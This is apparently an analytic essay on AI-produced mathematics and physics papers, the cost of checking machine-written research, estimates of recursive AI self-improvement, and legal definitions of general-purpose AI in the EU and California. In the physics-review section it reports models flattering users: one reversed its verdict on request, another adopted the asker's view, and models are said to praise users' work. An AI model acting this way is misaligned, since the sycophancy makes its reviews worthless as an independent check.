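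GPT-5.4 Pro's proof is original by one standard, because it took a route that experts had overlooked. The new method also settled a second conjecture from 1966 and gave a short proof of the conjecture that had taken Lichtman four years to prove. Tao thought it revealed a closer connection between random walks and the structure of whole numbers than anyone had made explicit, although in hindsight he saw hints in earlier papers. A stricter standard, which many admired human proofs would also fail, requires original work to introduce a new concept. The proof doesn't meet it, because random walks and the von Mangoldt function were both already known.

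### Searching and inventing

A LessWrong exchange about whether AGI is likely to arrive soon centres on the stricter standard. One sceptic argued that solving open problems is weak evidence of general intelligence because a system can often do it by searching among concepts that people already have, and that inventing useful new concepts would be much stronger evidence.

Others in the discussion raised AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the system keeps the best versions to change again. It found ways to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications. It also sped up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations, by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The sceptic was unimpressed, because a search like this should make gains wherever a problem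 has plenty of regular structure and a computer can score the answers.

Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well. As Gamburd points out, Lean can check a model's proofs at almost no cost, so developers can train the model on huge numbers of attempts without paying anyone to judge them. Nothing comparable exists for most of history, medicine or management. A model could therefore improve enormously at proving theorems without getting much better in those fields, and the training would not favor proofs that people can follow.

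New concepts are harder to define than new theorems. The sceptic admitted that a short program could print thousands of definitions by combining known properties, and that some would probably be new and useful. The sceptic would change their mind if a model produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needed them. The sceptic would also have been impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard ways of measuring curvature.

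Another participant doubted that invention was more than search. On this view, very creative people combine existing ideas as everyone else does, but they work faster, start with better ideas and waste less time on useless combinations. Concepts such as curvature did grow out of earlier ones over many years. Even if this view is right, models may not yet search well enough, and the participant thought they still couldn't notice when their work was going badly or pursue a plan for a long time.

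Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, has proposed a test that gives a model no existing ideas to combine. The model would receive no mathematical literature or theory, only a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916 about the size of certain whole numbers, and would have to decide whether it is true. Sarnak expects a model to fail because the known proof depends on large theories that mathematicians developed over decades. He is probably right, but no mathematician could pass either. Pierre Deligne, who proved the conjecture in the 1970s, used theories that other people had built.

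Supporters of the models complain that doubters raise the standard whenever a model meets it. When AI systems began to solve olympiad problems, Sarnak said that this revealed more about the competitions than about the machines. Jacob Tsimerman, his former doctoral student, asked him, "When would you change your mind?" In the days of GPT-2, one forum user predicted that language models would write mathematics that mathematicians found interesting. The user thought that GPT-3.5 had met this standard, but still heard the same arguments from doubters when that model came out. After the proof of problem 1196, the user considered the matter settled.

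The complaint about moving the line is fair against anyone who once treated solving an open problem as the test and now wants something harder. It is less fair against the LessWrong sceptic, who had avoided using "research" as the standard and had chosen new concepts instead. But the sceptic also suspected that even a new concept that mathematicians liked might be a poor sign of general intelligence, which makes it easy to move the line again.

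Someone else in the exchange suggested a clearer version, saying the sceptic's view seemed to imply that, over the next three years, no language model would produce a new concept that more than 10% of a field used or that appeared in a widely cited paper. The sceptic roughly agreed. The method from problem 1196 is the nearest candidate, since it came from a model's output and already has several applications. Whether it counts depends on how many mathematicians adopt it, and on whether a new way to combine two old tools is a concept or only a technique.

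Gowers's test for something more than counterexamples is whether AI can prove theorems using methods that are new and surprising but come to seem natural in hindsight. There is a good case that the proof of problem 1196 passes. The Navier–Stokes proof can't pass yet because nobody understands it.

### AlphaFold

A model that passed all these tests might still be able to do nothing but mathematics. In biology, a narrow system has already changed a whole field.

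A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. It compares the protein with related ones in other species to find places in the chain that tend to change together during evolution, which is a clue that they touch when the protein folds. A neural network trained on known structures then uses these clues to predict the position of every atom.

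In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. Biologists still have to confirm important details by experiment, and developing a drug requires more than a predicted shape. But AlphaFold turned what had often been a whole research project into a routine step, even though it could not read a sentence, choose a question or explain why a protein's shape matters.

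Great scientific output is therefore not enough to show that a system is general. A language model that solves a famous problem may have had less help from people than AlphaFold did, but how much less depends on the case. GPT-5.4 Pro worked alone on problem 1196, while the Navier–Stokes agents followed a strategy that people had been developing for years.

To find out whether a model is general, someone has to try it on different kinds of tasks. Anyone with access to Astra can ask it to draft a contract or play an unfamiliar game. The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is unreleased, so outsiders can't tell how much it can do besides mathematics.

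## Do many adequate papers speed up science?

An agent that produces an acceptable paper one time in four could still speed up science if its attempts were cheap enough. Razied argued along these lines in June 2023, in the discussion under *AI 17 the litany*, a round-up of AI news. Another participant had suggested that the first AIs to write research papers might not write them very well or move research in a useful direction, and might not improve for at least six months. Razied replied that papers of ordinary quality would do if there were enough of them. If a model could write a "mediocre but logically correct paper" for $50 of computing instead of $10,000 of a graduate student's salary, he thought progress would speed up by a factor of 200, and some of the extra research would make the models better still.

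Earlier in the exchange he had predicted fifty years of progress within months in subjects that don't depend much on physical experiments. The two figures are consistent, since fifty years of work at 200 times the usual pace would take three months.

Someone then brought up a tweet about an AI-written paper and asked whether Razied now strongly expected to die within six months. He didn't. He objected to the paper's subject and its use of a database, and said that models could already copy the style of a scientific paper very easily. He was waiting for models that made new contributions at slightly below human level and then learned from their own mediocre papers.

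A model that learns from its own papers needs most of them to be right. Razied assumes that they are, and the $50 doesn't include the cost of checking them.

### The price of a correct paper

Suppose each attempt at a paper costs c to write and v to check, and a share p of the attempts are correct. Someone who wants one correct paper will need 1/p attempts on average, so it will cost

$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

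Razied's prices for writing a paper are $50 for the machine and $10,000 for the student. If an expert's time to check each manuscript costs $1,000, and 25% of the machine's papers and 90% of the student's are correct, a correct paper costs $4,200 from the machine and $12,222 from the student. The machine is then about 3 times cheaper, compared with 200 times cheaper for writing alone. The checking cost and the two percentages are only illustrations, although Claude Opus 5.5 did pass about 27% of its attempts at whole physics projects. If formal proof in a language such as Lean cut the cost of checking to $50, the machine would be about 28 times cheaper.

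The table shows how many times cheaper the machine's correct papers would be than the student's under other assumptions. The student is right 90% of the time in every case.

| Cost of checking one paper | Machine right 25% of the time | Machine right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.8 | 3 |
| $1,000 | 3 | 10 |
| $50 | 28 | 100 |
| Nothing | 56 | 200 |

Razied's factor of 200 holds only if checking is free and the machine makes no more mistakes than the student. If the machine is right a quarter of the time and checking costs more than about $3,800, its correct papers cost more than the student's.

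Writing may already cost less than Razied imagined, at least for parts of a paper. The blog post *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes nine research tasks that its author gave to AI agents. A typical prompt named a quantity to estimate, a way to simulate data and the properties a good method should have, and the agent had to find the method. The agents took about 15 minutes per task, and all nine tasks cost about $60, or about $7 each, including the models' evaluation of the results. The author would have been impressed to get any of the results from a graduate student after one or two months of full-time work, though this is one expert's opinion of work in a familiar area. Lowering the cost of writing from $50 to $7 in the formula reduces the cost of the machine's correct paper only from $4,200 to $4,028, because nearly all the money goes on checking.

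AI might also make checking easier. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A rerun can catch a paper whose numbers did not come from its code, which was a common fault in the agents' papers that Lee and colleagues studied. But if the method is wrong and the code follows it faithfully, the rerun will still match the paper. Schwartz could catch such mistakes because he had picked a calculation he could have done himself. A physicist who checks papers that way saves time, but the number of physicists able to do it stays the same.

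### Who pays for the checking

An author usually pays for writing a paper, while referees and readers bear the cost of checking it. Suppose a journal accepts only 1% of an author's machine-written papers. At $50 per paper, each acceptance costs the author $5,000, which is still half the student's salary. Referees spend $100,000 worth of their time checking the 100 manuscripts, at $1,000 each. Cheap writing therefore gives authors a reason to submit papers they would once have thrown away, which lowers the share of submissions that are correct.

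Donald Hobson, who answered Razied in the 2023 discussion, imagined an extreme case in which good papers become 100 times easier to write and bad ones a million times easier, but telling them apart becomes only twice as easy. If the two kinds began in equal numbers and output rose in proportion to ease, there would be 10,000 bad papers for every good one. If the cost of checking a paper fell from $1,000 to $500, a reader who picked papers at random would spend about $5 million to find a good one. Instead of picking at random, readers would probably rely more on authors they already trusted, which would make it harder for an unknown author with a good paper to get noticed.

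Hobson listed other ways Razied's prediction could fail. AI might write so slowly that all the world's computers would produce fewer papers than human scientists do, though that looks unlikely now that OpenAI has published 722 mathematics manuscripts in a day. People might keep the AI locked down for safety and trust none of its results. Or the most insightful 1% of scientists might drive much of the progress, so that more average papers would add only small improvements to existing ideas. This last possibility is the hardest to answer because it would limit the gain even if every paper were correct.

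### The steps that stay slow

A paper is only one part of a research project. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If writing is 30% of the work and becomes 200 times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of about 1.4. Making the writing instantaneous would hardly change that factor. Doing the other 70% in half the time would raise it to 2.8, so a modest improvement to experiments and checking would speed up the project more than any further improvement in writing.

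The extra checking can also cancel the gain. Suppose checking was 10% of the original work, and a reader now has to check four manuscripts instead of one to find a correct one. Checking then takes as long as 40% of the old project. The remaining 60% is unchanged, so the project takes about as long as before.

Anthropic has run into this with software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was producing 2.6 million public commits (saved batches of changes) a week on GitHub. Readers of a theoretical physics paper usually can't check it as directly as a programmer can check a program by running it.

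Razied had allowed for slow experiments by limiting his prediction to subjects that need few of them. He counted AI safety as one, so he expected people either to die quickly or to solve the safety problem. Hobson objected that even a complete book on how to build safe AI would protect nobody if the company with the most chips ignored it. Razied suggested looking for safety ideas that also made models better at following the spirit of an instruction, since companies would adopt those for their own reasons. Hobson thought such ideas would be harder to find than ordinary improvements, and that somebody could still add the safety code to a program and forget to run it. Adoption is a slow step too, and more papers don't necessarily speed it up.

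### GPT-5's idea in *Physics Letters B*

Late in 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that the journal *Physics Letters B* had published his paper based on an idea from GPT-5. He called it the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI publicised it.

The paper is about whether physicists can add nonlinear terms to quantum field theory without breaking special relativity. In ordinary quantum theory, the equation for how a state changes is linear, so adding two solutions gives a third. In a nonlinear theory, the equation depends on the state itself, and this no longer works. Jonathan Oppenheim (2025), in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, objected that the answer was 35 years old. In 1990, Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had shown that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics would allow faster-than-light signals.

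On 7 December Oppenheim added a more serious objection. The paper is supposed to be about nonlinear changes, but GPT-5's criterion detects non-local changes, in which something at one place directly affects a distant place. It does not detect changes that are nonlinear but local. He considers the mathematics technically correct but irrelevant to the problem.

Hsu replied that a nonlinear theory by Kaplan and Rajendran fails the paper's conditions, so the conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He also thought the question deserved a closer look because other physicists still propose such theories, which is a fair defence of the topic. The Kaplan and Rajendran example answers the objection about the criterion only if the theory fails because it is nonlinear, not because something in it is non-local.

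If Oppenheim is right, the journal's reviewers missed a deep flaw in a paper that looked exactly like the mediocre but correct ones in Razied's argument. Oppenheim himself first described the paper as correct but unnecessary and found the flaw only on closer inspection.

He also had other models review the paper. Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough, then reversed its verdict when he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 recognised that the paper contributed nothing new. None of the models he tried noticed that the criterion was wrong. He told a model that another paper, by Aziz and Howl in *Nature* on gravity and quantum entanglement, contained at least two significant mistakes. The model could not find them, but it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed after reading a critique he had helped to write. These are a few informal trials with 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But a reviewer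 that adopts the opinion of whoever is asking is not an independent check.

A reviewer's mistakes also matter more when most submissions are wrong. Suppose reviewers accept every correct paper but miss the flaw in one out of ten wrong papers. Of 100 papers by the student, ten are wrong and one gets through, so about 1% of the accepted papers are wrong. Of 100 papers by the machine, 75 are wrong and seven or eight get through alongside the 25 correct ones, so about 23% of the accepted papers are wrong.

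### Physicists expect a flood

Oppenheim wrote that the rise in the number of papers was already noticeable, but he gave no figures. He thought AI would help the best researchers, but also make many of their results hard to find among papers that look scholarly but have no substance. He also defended mediocre papers by people, up to a point, because writing them trains students and sustains a community that remembers what its field has already tried and can recognise good work. On that view, the student's $10,000 salary helps to train a future physicist as well as produce a paper, so replacing the student saves less than it appears to.

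Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* is bleaker. Woit believes that even before AI, fundamental theory had no way to suppress worthless papers, and physicists were under strong pressure to produce more of them. He fears that the new ones will overwhelm the field. Sabine, a commenter on his post, also expected a flood of papers, but hoped that if a machine could invent another hypothetical family of particles and produce the calculations ready to submit, journals might finally refuse such papers from anyone. Woit saw no reason to expect journals to start telling good work from bad. Another commenter, Joka, reported that at least one journal from a large publisher had begun to use AI for its referee reports, so it needed fewer referees. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes the automated journals that Hobson had imagined.

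Scientists also receive claims from people outside research. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), the LessWrong user eggsyntax writes that many more people have wrongly believed that a language model helped them make a breakthrough than have actually made one. eggsyntax advises these people to show their work to a model they have not discussed it with, without revealing that it is theirs, because models tend to praise what a user has written. They should then make a specific prediction and test it before contacting anyone. This would move some of the work of checking back to the author. One reader doubted that anyone able to do original research would be fooled this way, and eggsyntax doesn't give a count of how many people have been.

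It is hard to know how large the flood is without counts. Even a count of submissions would not show its size, because it would include good papers that authors finished sooner with AI's help.

### How much faster AI research has become

AI research is the best place to look for the acceleration Razied expected, because better models can help build their successors. But *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies, which also sell the models, choose to release. It says the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the trend.

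Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gathered several of the available figures.

| Figure | Whose figure it is | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 times as many lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's own | Amount of code |
| About 4 times the productivity | Anthropic's own | Staff opinion |
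| Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic's own | Choices about research |
| 100 times the share of research compute spent on coding by AI, in six months | OpenAI's own | Use of AI |
| 1.4 to 2 times the productivity | METR's survey | Technical workers' opinion |

None of these figures measures how fast research is advancing. An eightfold increase in lines of code, like a 200-fold increase in papers, doesn't show how much of the new material was worth having. People are also poor judges of their own speed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

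They use it anyway, to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. This would require a loop. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models, and these add to the research effort. The loop can sustain an acceleration only if

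$$r\times k\times x>1$$

Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort. The researchers set r at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort had both been tripling every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score based on many benchmarks, and k is 6.5 because a 1% gain in efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. Finally, x is how much research effort increases for each point on the ECI, and it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

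To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, each point has added about 9%, because sixteen 9% increases compound to a roughly fourfold gain. At 15% a point, the researchers would now be more than nine times as productive.

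Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on until the total is about 2.4%. But progress would fade if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. If AI had only doubled productivity, as at the top of METR's range, each point would have added about 4%. But the threshold could also be lower. In one estimate the researchers cite, algorithms become ten times more efficient each year instead of three. The same formula then gives a threshold of about 7%, and 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI's hundredfold increase in AI coding suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than the researchers assumed, which would raise the threshold. Their best guess is that AI research has not crossed the threshold, but they would need much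 better data to be confident.

### Delayed or absent

The strongest reason to expect more acceleration later is that 9% is an average over more than a year. If, hypothetically, the first eight of the 16 points made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the next eight raised the total to four times, the later points would have added about 14% each, almost enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

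Money can also strengthen the loop, because a company with better models can earn more, buy more chips and train better models again, even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Use of AI elsewhere in the economy may be at an early stage. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that the researchers cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

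Some obstacles may remain as models improve, though. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips, so most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Some algorithms help only when a company also trains larger models. Others have a natural limit. For example, a program that already runs at half its hardware's maximum speed can get only twice as fast. Local opposition also led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

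Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could improve in spurts, speeding up one part of the work until another part limits progress. They expect the fastest gains where a computer can easily check results, as in mathematics and software. Science that depends on slow or ambiguous experiments could lag far behind.

Unless somebody measures what each new model adds, nobody can disprove a prediction that the effect is merely late, however many disappointing years pass. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic could have assigned the two models to research teams at random and compared how much useful work the teams finished. Under this model of the loop, it would sustain itself if the teams with Opus 4.8 finished at least 15% more. Anthropic would need many teams to detect a difference that small, and judges who didn't know which model each team had used.

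## How laws define a general model

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has usually required companies that sell a general AI model in the European Union to document how they trained and tested it, give information to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

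### The EU definition

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality" and be able to do a "wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Developers must also be able to build it into a variety of other systems. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, such as the next word of a web page. The Act gives this method only as an example, so a model trained in another way could also qualify. The European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the definition gives companies no specific criteria for assessing their own models.

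The Act doesn't specify whether "significant generality" means performing a wide range of tasks or being able to handle unfamiliar problems, which Chollet's followers consider the real test. Under the second meaning, two models with the same range of tasks could differ in generality. The Act also doesn't specify how much generality is significant. According to Recital 98, one of the explanatory notes that introduce the Act, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and has trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision.

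"Competently" requires a level of skill without specifying it. In the DeepMind grid, a competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, but a judge could also decide that a model is competent if people find it useful enough to pay for. It is also unclear whether a model counts as competent if it needs careful prompting or a harness to perform well.

Whether a model can do a "wide range of distinct tasks" depends on how finely someone divides the work. Translation among 50 languages could be one task, or 2,450 if each direction between each pair counts separately. A model that only translated would have a very wide range by the second count and almost none by the first.

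The definition also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company relies on it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service. But proving theorems isn't obviously essential to ChatGPT, so a company might do research with a very capable model for months before these duties clearly apply.

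### A number in place of a judgement

The Commission decided it couldn't list the tasks a general model must perform, because models and their uses vary so much. It had also considered benchmarks, but its draft described them as "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*.

The final guidelines of July 2025 contain a test that most companies can easily apply. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

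Companies typically use about that much computation to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but values it for combining a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission put language on the list because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It thinks image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but can still be flexible enough for many tasks.

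The draft set the threshold ten times lower. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft also presumed that a model above the threshold was general-purpose unless a company rebutted this, while the final text treats the threshold as only "an indicative criterion". The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were academic projects, unlike the commercial models it wanted to cover.

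The test has exceptions for models above the threshold whose abilities are too narrow to be general-purpose, and for models below it whose abilities are wide enough. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes the test as "not an absolute rule". But a note in the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* omits the exceptions, so a company that read only the note could reasonably think the test has none.

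The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, appears to have left the definition unchanged. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) still quote the original wording in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which uses data up to 30 July. They report that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice general validity, which affects how companies comply but not which models count as general. The Commission can change the 10²³ threshold without amending the Act, because the figure appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

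### Large models that do one thing

The guidelines apply the test to several imaginary models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Meets the test? | General-purpose, in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on varied web text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
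| Fills in missing parts of images | Yes | No |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Generates sound effects | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

Each "No" in the last column assumes that the model does nothing else competently. AlphaFold would presumably fail for the same reasons as the weather model, although it changed a field of science.

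The verdicts on the music model and the image generator are hard to reconcile. The music model meets the test because the Commission counts sung lyrics as speech, but the Commission then considers it too narrow because it only makes music. An image generator only makes images, yet the Commission thinks it may be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks. The range of uses for pictures, such as advertisements, diagrams and product designs, could justify the distinction, but then someone has to decide which uses count as distinct tasks, and the test was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

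### Two models on either side of the line

For many language models, a company can estimate training compute with a simple rule from the guidelines:

$$C\approx 6\times P\times D$$

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to compute how each parameter should change.

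A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it.

The second model is only 14% larger, but its developer trained it on 7.5 times as much text. If both developers used a broad selection of web pages, both models can attempt nearly the same tasks, such as summarising an article or writing a short program. The second will probably do most of them better and know more about rare subjects. The models therefore differ mainly in how well they perform, which still matters under a definition that requires competence. But a model's generality does not change suddenly at 10²³ FLOP. The first model would have reached that threshold with about 2.4 trillion tokens, 19% more text than it had, and few users would have noticed the difference.

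The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a company that reports 8.4 × 10²² may have used 1.09 × 10²³, which is above the threshold.

Recital 98's standard of a billion parameters and the Commission's compute threshold give opposite results for two real models that the Commission used to set the threshold. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, so it falls below the threshold. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so it exceeds the threshold.

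More capable models will also fall below a fixed compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a 10²³ FLOP model from July 2025 with about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP a year later. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can reduce the count further, because the developer doesn't have to include the compute that trained the larger model.

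### Generality of output in California

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a similar category called a "foundation model". According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

Output is a different standard from ability. A music generator that can imitate any style arguably has general output, although the Commission would call it too narrow. The reference to design also makes the developer's intention relevant. A company could argue that it designed a model only to write programs, even if the model is also good at law and medicine. That argument would fail under the EU definition, which depends on what the model can do.

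California's definition also doesn't require competence. GPT-2 fits it easily, since its training data was varied and it could at least attempt several kinds of task. It is less clear whether GPT-2 would meet the EU definition, because its summaries were poor.

California's courts may never have to decide such cases, because nearly all the duties in SB 53 apply only to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, late amendments excluded foundation models below this threshold. Almost any model that large will be a language model that can do a very wide range of tasks. The wording about generality would matter only if somebody used that much compute to train a model for a single purpose, such as forecasting the weather.

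Each year, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a foundation model. The department should favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and "generality of output" would meet both criteria poorly.

### Fifty-two definitions

Most of the other governments that have defined this kind of AI have left generality out of their definitions. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance and strategies from 20 jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Seventeen of these jurisdictions have a total of 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or something close to it. Just over two thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

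The researchers looked for six features in the definitions: large scale, variety of tasks, training on unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and the potential for high impact. Only the EU's definitions include all six, but the researchers based their list partly on the EU Act. Eighteen definitions include none, because they define generative AI by what it produces, such as text or images, and so cover a program that writes only birthday verses as well as GPT-6 Astra.

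In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions, a company has to decide whether its model fits a written description. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable trigger and allow an authority to designate a model.

Governments are also more likely to define these models in non-binding documents, where the definition has the least effect. Nearly half of those documents include a definition, but only five of the 20 binding ones do: the EU Act, two Korean instruments, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on the courts' own use of AI. The other 15 impose duties without defining the class of model.

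### The model or the system built on it

Under the EU Act, a model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The developer of a general-purpose model has the duties for models, while the firm that builds the system may have others. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that uses a general-purpose model. A collection of narrow models, which is a form Karnofsky's PASTA could take, wouldn't qualify even if the models could together do every job in a laboratory.

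Legal definitions often leave the boundary between AI models and AI systems unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms in academic papers and official documents, but only 43 of AI models. For neural networks, they propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and the network's architecture, and "system" should mean the model plus other components, including an interface. SB 53 doesn't separate the two, since it defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system".

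Sun and colleagues propose definitions that count a harness as part of the system. Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on unfamiliar games with the same network, so the model could fall short of a standard of generality that the system meets. Testing the model alone isn't really possible, because a network only assigns probabilities to tokens until some software runs it. Anyone measuring what a model can do has to choose that software first.

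The Commission's test avoids this choice by counting only training, but it therefore doesn't measure what a harness adds. A firm could give a model below the line web search, a place to keep notes and permission to run programs, and the system might then do far more kinds of work without further training. A firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, that would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while building a harness uses no training compute. The Commission pays more attention to tools for the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those above 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company disputes that classification, the Commission advises it to describe how it expects the model to use tools.

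Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether to hold the developer of a model or the developer of a system built on it responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of their application had led the model to produce the material.

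In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the service, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

### For and against the vague term

A vague definition and a precise test can each make up for some of the other's faults. Most companies can multiply two numbers before training to find out whether their model will exceed 10²³ FLOP, and a company with an unusual model can still argue about the wording of the definition. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²² FLOP can't be sure of escaping the rules, because the Commission could still find that its model is general. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might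 be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*. Officials would have needed a long time to assess the range of tasks each model could perform.

The combination works less well for models just below the threshold. The developer knows most about what such a model can do but has little reason to volunteer that it is general, and officials may not know the model exists.

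Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think laws should target particular uses of AI and their effects rather than general models. A general model has no single purpose, so it has no single set of risks. The main worry may be discrimination when people use it to choose job applicants, and security when they use it to write programs. Rules that cover all its uses can refer only to what those uses share, such as compute and model size. Wang and colleagues consider these easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, and expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would rely on technical measures sparingly.

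Some governments already do this without defining generality. A 2026 Brazilian resolution covers people who distribute synthetic election material, whether a general or a narrow model produced it.

The objection is convincing for hiring and elections, but weaker for the duties that the EU attaches to the 10²³ threshold. A bank can't tell what text a model was trained on, but the developer can document this once for everyone who builds on the model. Schwab and colleagues also give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can generate them depends on the developer's choices about training data and safety training, and people may then use the model anywhere.

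A rough test is enough for documentation duties like these, because the Commission mainly needs to find developers whose models many other firms will use. The test would be a poor basis for stricter duties, because it puts the 600-million-parameter model from the Commission's examples in the same class as Astra.

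## How laws and developers decide which models are powerful enough to regulate

The EU places stricter duties on companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They have to test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

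### A standard that moves with the best models

A model usually falls into this class because it has "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. "Most advanced" presumably refers to a group of models, though read literally it could mean only the single best one, and the Act doesn't specify how large the group is.

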